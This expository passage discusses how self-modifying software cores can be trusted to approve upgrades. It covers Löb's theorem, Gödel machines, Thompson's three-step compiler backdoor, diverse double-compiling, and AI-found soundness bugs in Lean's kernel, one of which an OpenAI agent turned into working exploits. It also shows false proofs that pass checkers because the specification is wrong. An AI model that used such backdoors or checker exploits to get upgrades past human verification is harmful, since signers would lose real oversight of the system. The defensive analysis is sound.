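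Complete trust in successors would also cause problems. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point but may wait whenever it can prove that a successor will press it. Each version can leave the job to the next, so none ever presses the button. This *procrastination paradox* is a failure of liveness.

Most upgrades to a core don't run into Löb's theorem. For the spending permission, engineers have to prove that the code compares each payment with a limit, which is a fact about the code rather than about provability. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle if the new core will also approve later cores based on its own proofs, because the old core's proof must then cover all of them. Designers can avoid this by requiring the original checker to approve every later version, but then the system can never improve the logic it uses for approval.

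Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* (2003) is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It starts with a utility function that measures success and axioms about its hardware, its environment and its own code. While one part of the program acts, another searches for a proof that switching to some new code now would give higher expected utility than continuing the search. When the searcher finds such a proof, the program switches. The expected utility of continuing already accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so Schmidhuber argued that the first switch the machine can prove worthwhile is the best choice available.

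The machine approves a new proof searcher in the same way as any other code. It can easily approve one that provably gives the same answers in half the time. But a new searcher may be valuable mainly for the rewrites it will find later. To count their benefits, the old searcher would have to infer "this is true" from "the new searcher will have proved this", and Löb's theorem prevents it from making this inference. Proving that a change is beneficial is also impractical for most real changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

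A Gödel machine would adopt the spending permission if it could prove that doing so raised its utility. If the utility function counted completed purchases but not the money spent, buying ten copies would score higher than buying one.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

Even a correct proof about the core's source code may not apply to the program that runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Compilers are often written in the language they compile, so each version of the compiler compiles the next. Thompson's attack has three steps:

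1. Change the compiler's source so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. Change it again so that it inserts both changes whenever it compiles its own source.
3. Compile this version, install it, and restore the original source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another infected compiler, and nobody can detect the infection by reading the source. An attacker could use the same method to make a core accept payments of any size from one particular agent, even though the signers had read and approved clean source code.

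David Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler. Suppose engineers suspect compiler A and have its source code:

1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, A₁, consists of different instructions from A but should behave the same.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, byte by byte.

If A has not been tampered with, A and A₁ do the same thing when they compile, so A₂ should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, A₂ comes out clean and differs from A. T can be slow and have bugs, as long as it compiles A's source correctly. The method also requires A to produce the same output every time it compiles the same source. In 2009 Wheeler reported trying the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that contained a deliberate attack.

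A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so an attack written openly in the source would pass.

### Second opinions on proofs

A core that accepts proofs depends on its proof checker. In 2026, people used AI to find serious bugs in one of the most popular checkers, Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel makes the final check on every proof. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a fix on 22 July closed a hole that would have let a malicious program prove anything. Patrick Hulin found the hole with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

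Three days later Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in another language. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of an expression. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version failed to verify a name there, a bug its developers had already fixed.

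Some users suggested restricting the tools that can build such proofs. De Moura rejected the idea because those tools are untrusted and an attacker could write the proof file directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, used the episode to argue against storing complete proofs for separate checkers, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson knew of no case where a separate checker had caught a false proof that got past a prover's kernel. But two days later de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for a second checker, although Selsam was searching for bugs, not checking ordinary proofs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, add that a later release fixed three more soundness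 problems, and that an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two working exploits.

A second checker helps most when it was written independently of the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from Lean's official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. Lean4lean did share the bug behind the false disproof.

Lean now also comes with checkers that have themselves been verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. It assumes that the set theory is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a proof in Lean needs some such assumption. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

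Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a false proof through. The compiler that built con-leche could also be faulty. To reduce the compiler risk, Lean's developers translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A different compiler builds con-ron, and the same fault is unlikely to affect both compilers. The developers are also simplifying the official kernel. They make each change in con-leche as well and repair its proof, so they no longer rely only on tests to show that a change is sound.

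Large proofs now get several checks. According to *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), in one recheck of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no type-checking errors.

Errors can still enter outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of a few lines with Lean's usual check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text.

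Two teams could separately write the new check for the spending permission, and the core could refuse any payment that either version rejects. This would catch many mistakes made by only one team, but not the copying flaw, because both teams would be following the same two rules.

### Deciding that the specification should change

The routes differ in what they rely on and in which mistakes they can catch:

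| Route | What must be trusted | Would it catch a forgotten permission check? | Would it catch the ten copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The signers, their keys, the updater, the start-up code | Only if the signers notice | Only if the signers notice |
| Proof by the old core | The old checker, its logic, the model of the machine | Yes | No |
| Successors that approve successors | The same, plus assumptions about the system's own reasoning | Yes | No |
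| Gödel machine | Its axioms, its proof searcher, its utility function | Only if the utility function penalises it | Only if the utility function penalises it |
| Independent checkers and compilers | That they don't share a fault, and that the specification is right | Usually | No |

Only the signers could notice that the two rules are no longer enough. Kang and Kim list four conditions for a safety proof to show that a deployed system is safe: a sound checker, a consistent theory, the right definition of safety, and a model that matches the real system. Verified and independent checkers help with the first condition, but the copying flaw is a mistake in the definition of safety.

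More checkers don't help with that kind of mistake. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The version used subtraction that gives 0 instead of a negative number, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20 because 6 − 20 came out as 0. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, although the pair was a correct answer for only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

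*Algebraic World Model* (2026) found a similar pattern in proofs about games. Two checking methods each rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but neither detected changes to the game's rules or theorems stated about the wrong goal.

The company in the spending example needs a third rule, perhaps that an agent's own spending plus whatever it lets its helpers spend must stay within its limit. An agent with $100 could then give a helper $40 and keep $60. Engineers can prove that a new core obeys this rule, but they can't prove that it is the rule the company needs. For example, if the limit resets at midnight, an agent could still spend $100 at 11:59 p.m. and another $100 two minutes later, which the company may or may not want to allow.

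A core can therefore use separate procedures for the two kinds of change. The old core can install an update that leaves the specification's text unchanged as soon as it has checked a proof, but people have to sign an update that changes the specification. Antahkarana exempts changes that only tighten its policy, but a new kind of permission still needs a signature. Software can help the signers by searching for actions that the old and new rules treat differently, such as an agent's first payment to a stranger. The signers can then concentrate on a few lines of rules and some examples, and rely on the proof for the thousands of lines of code that enforce those rules.
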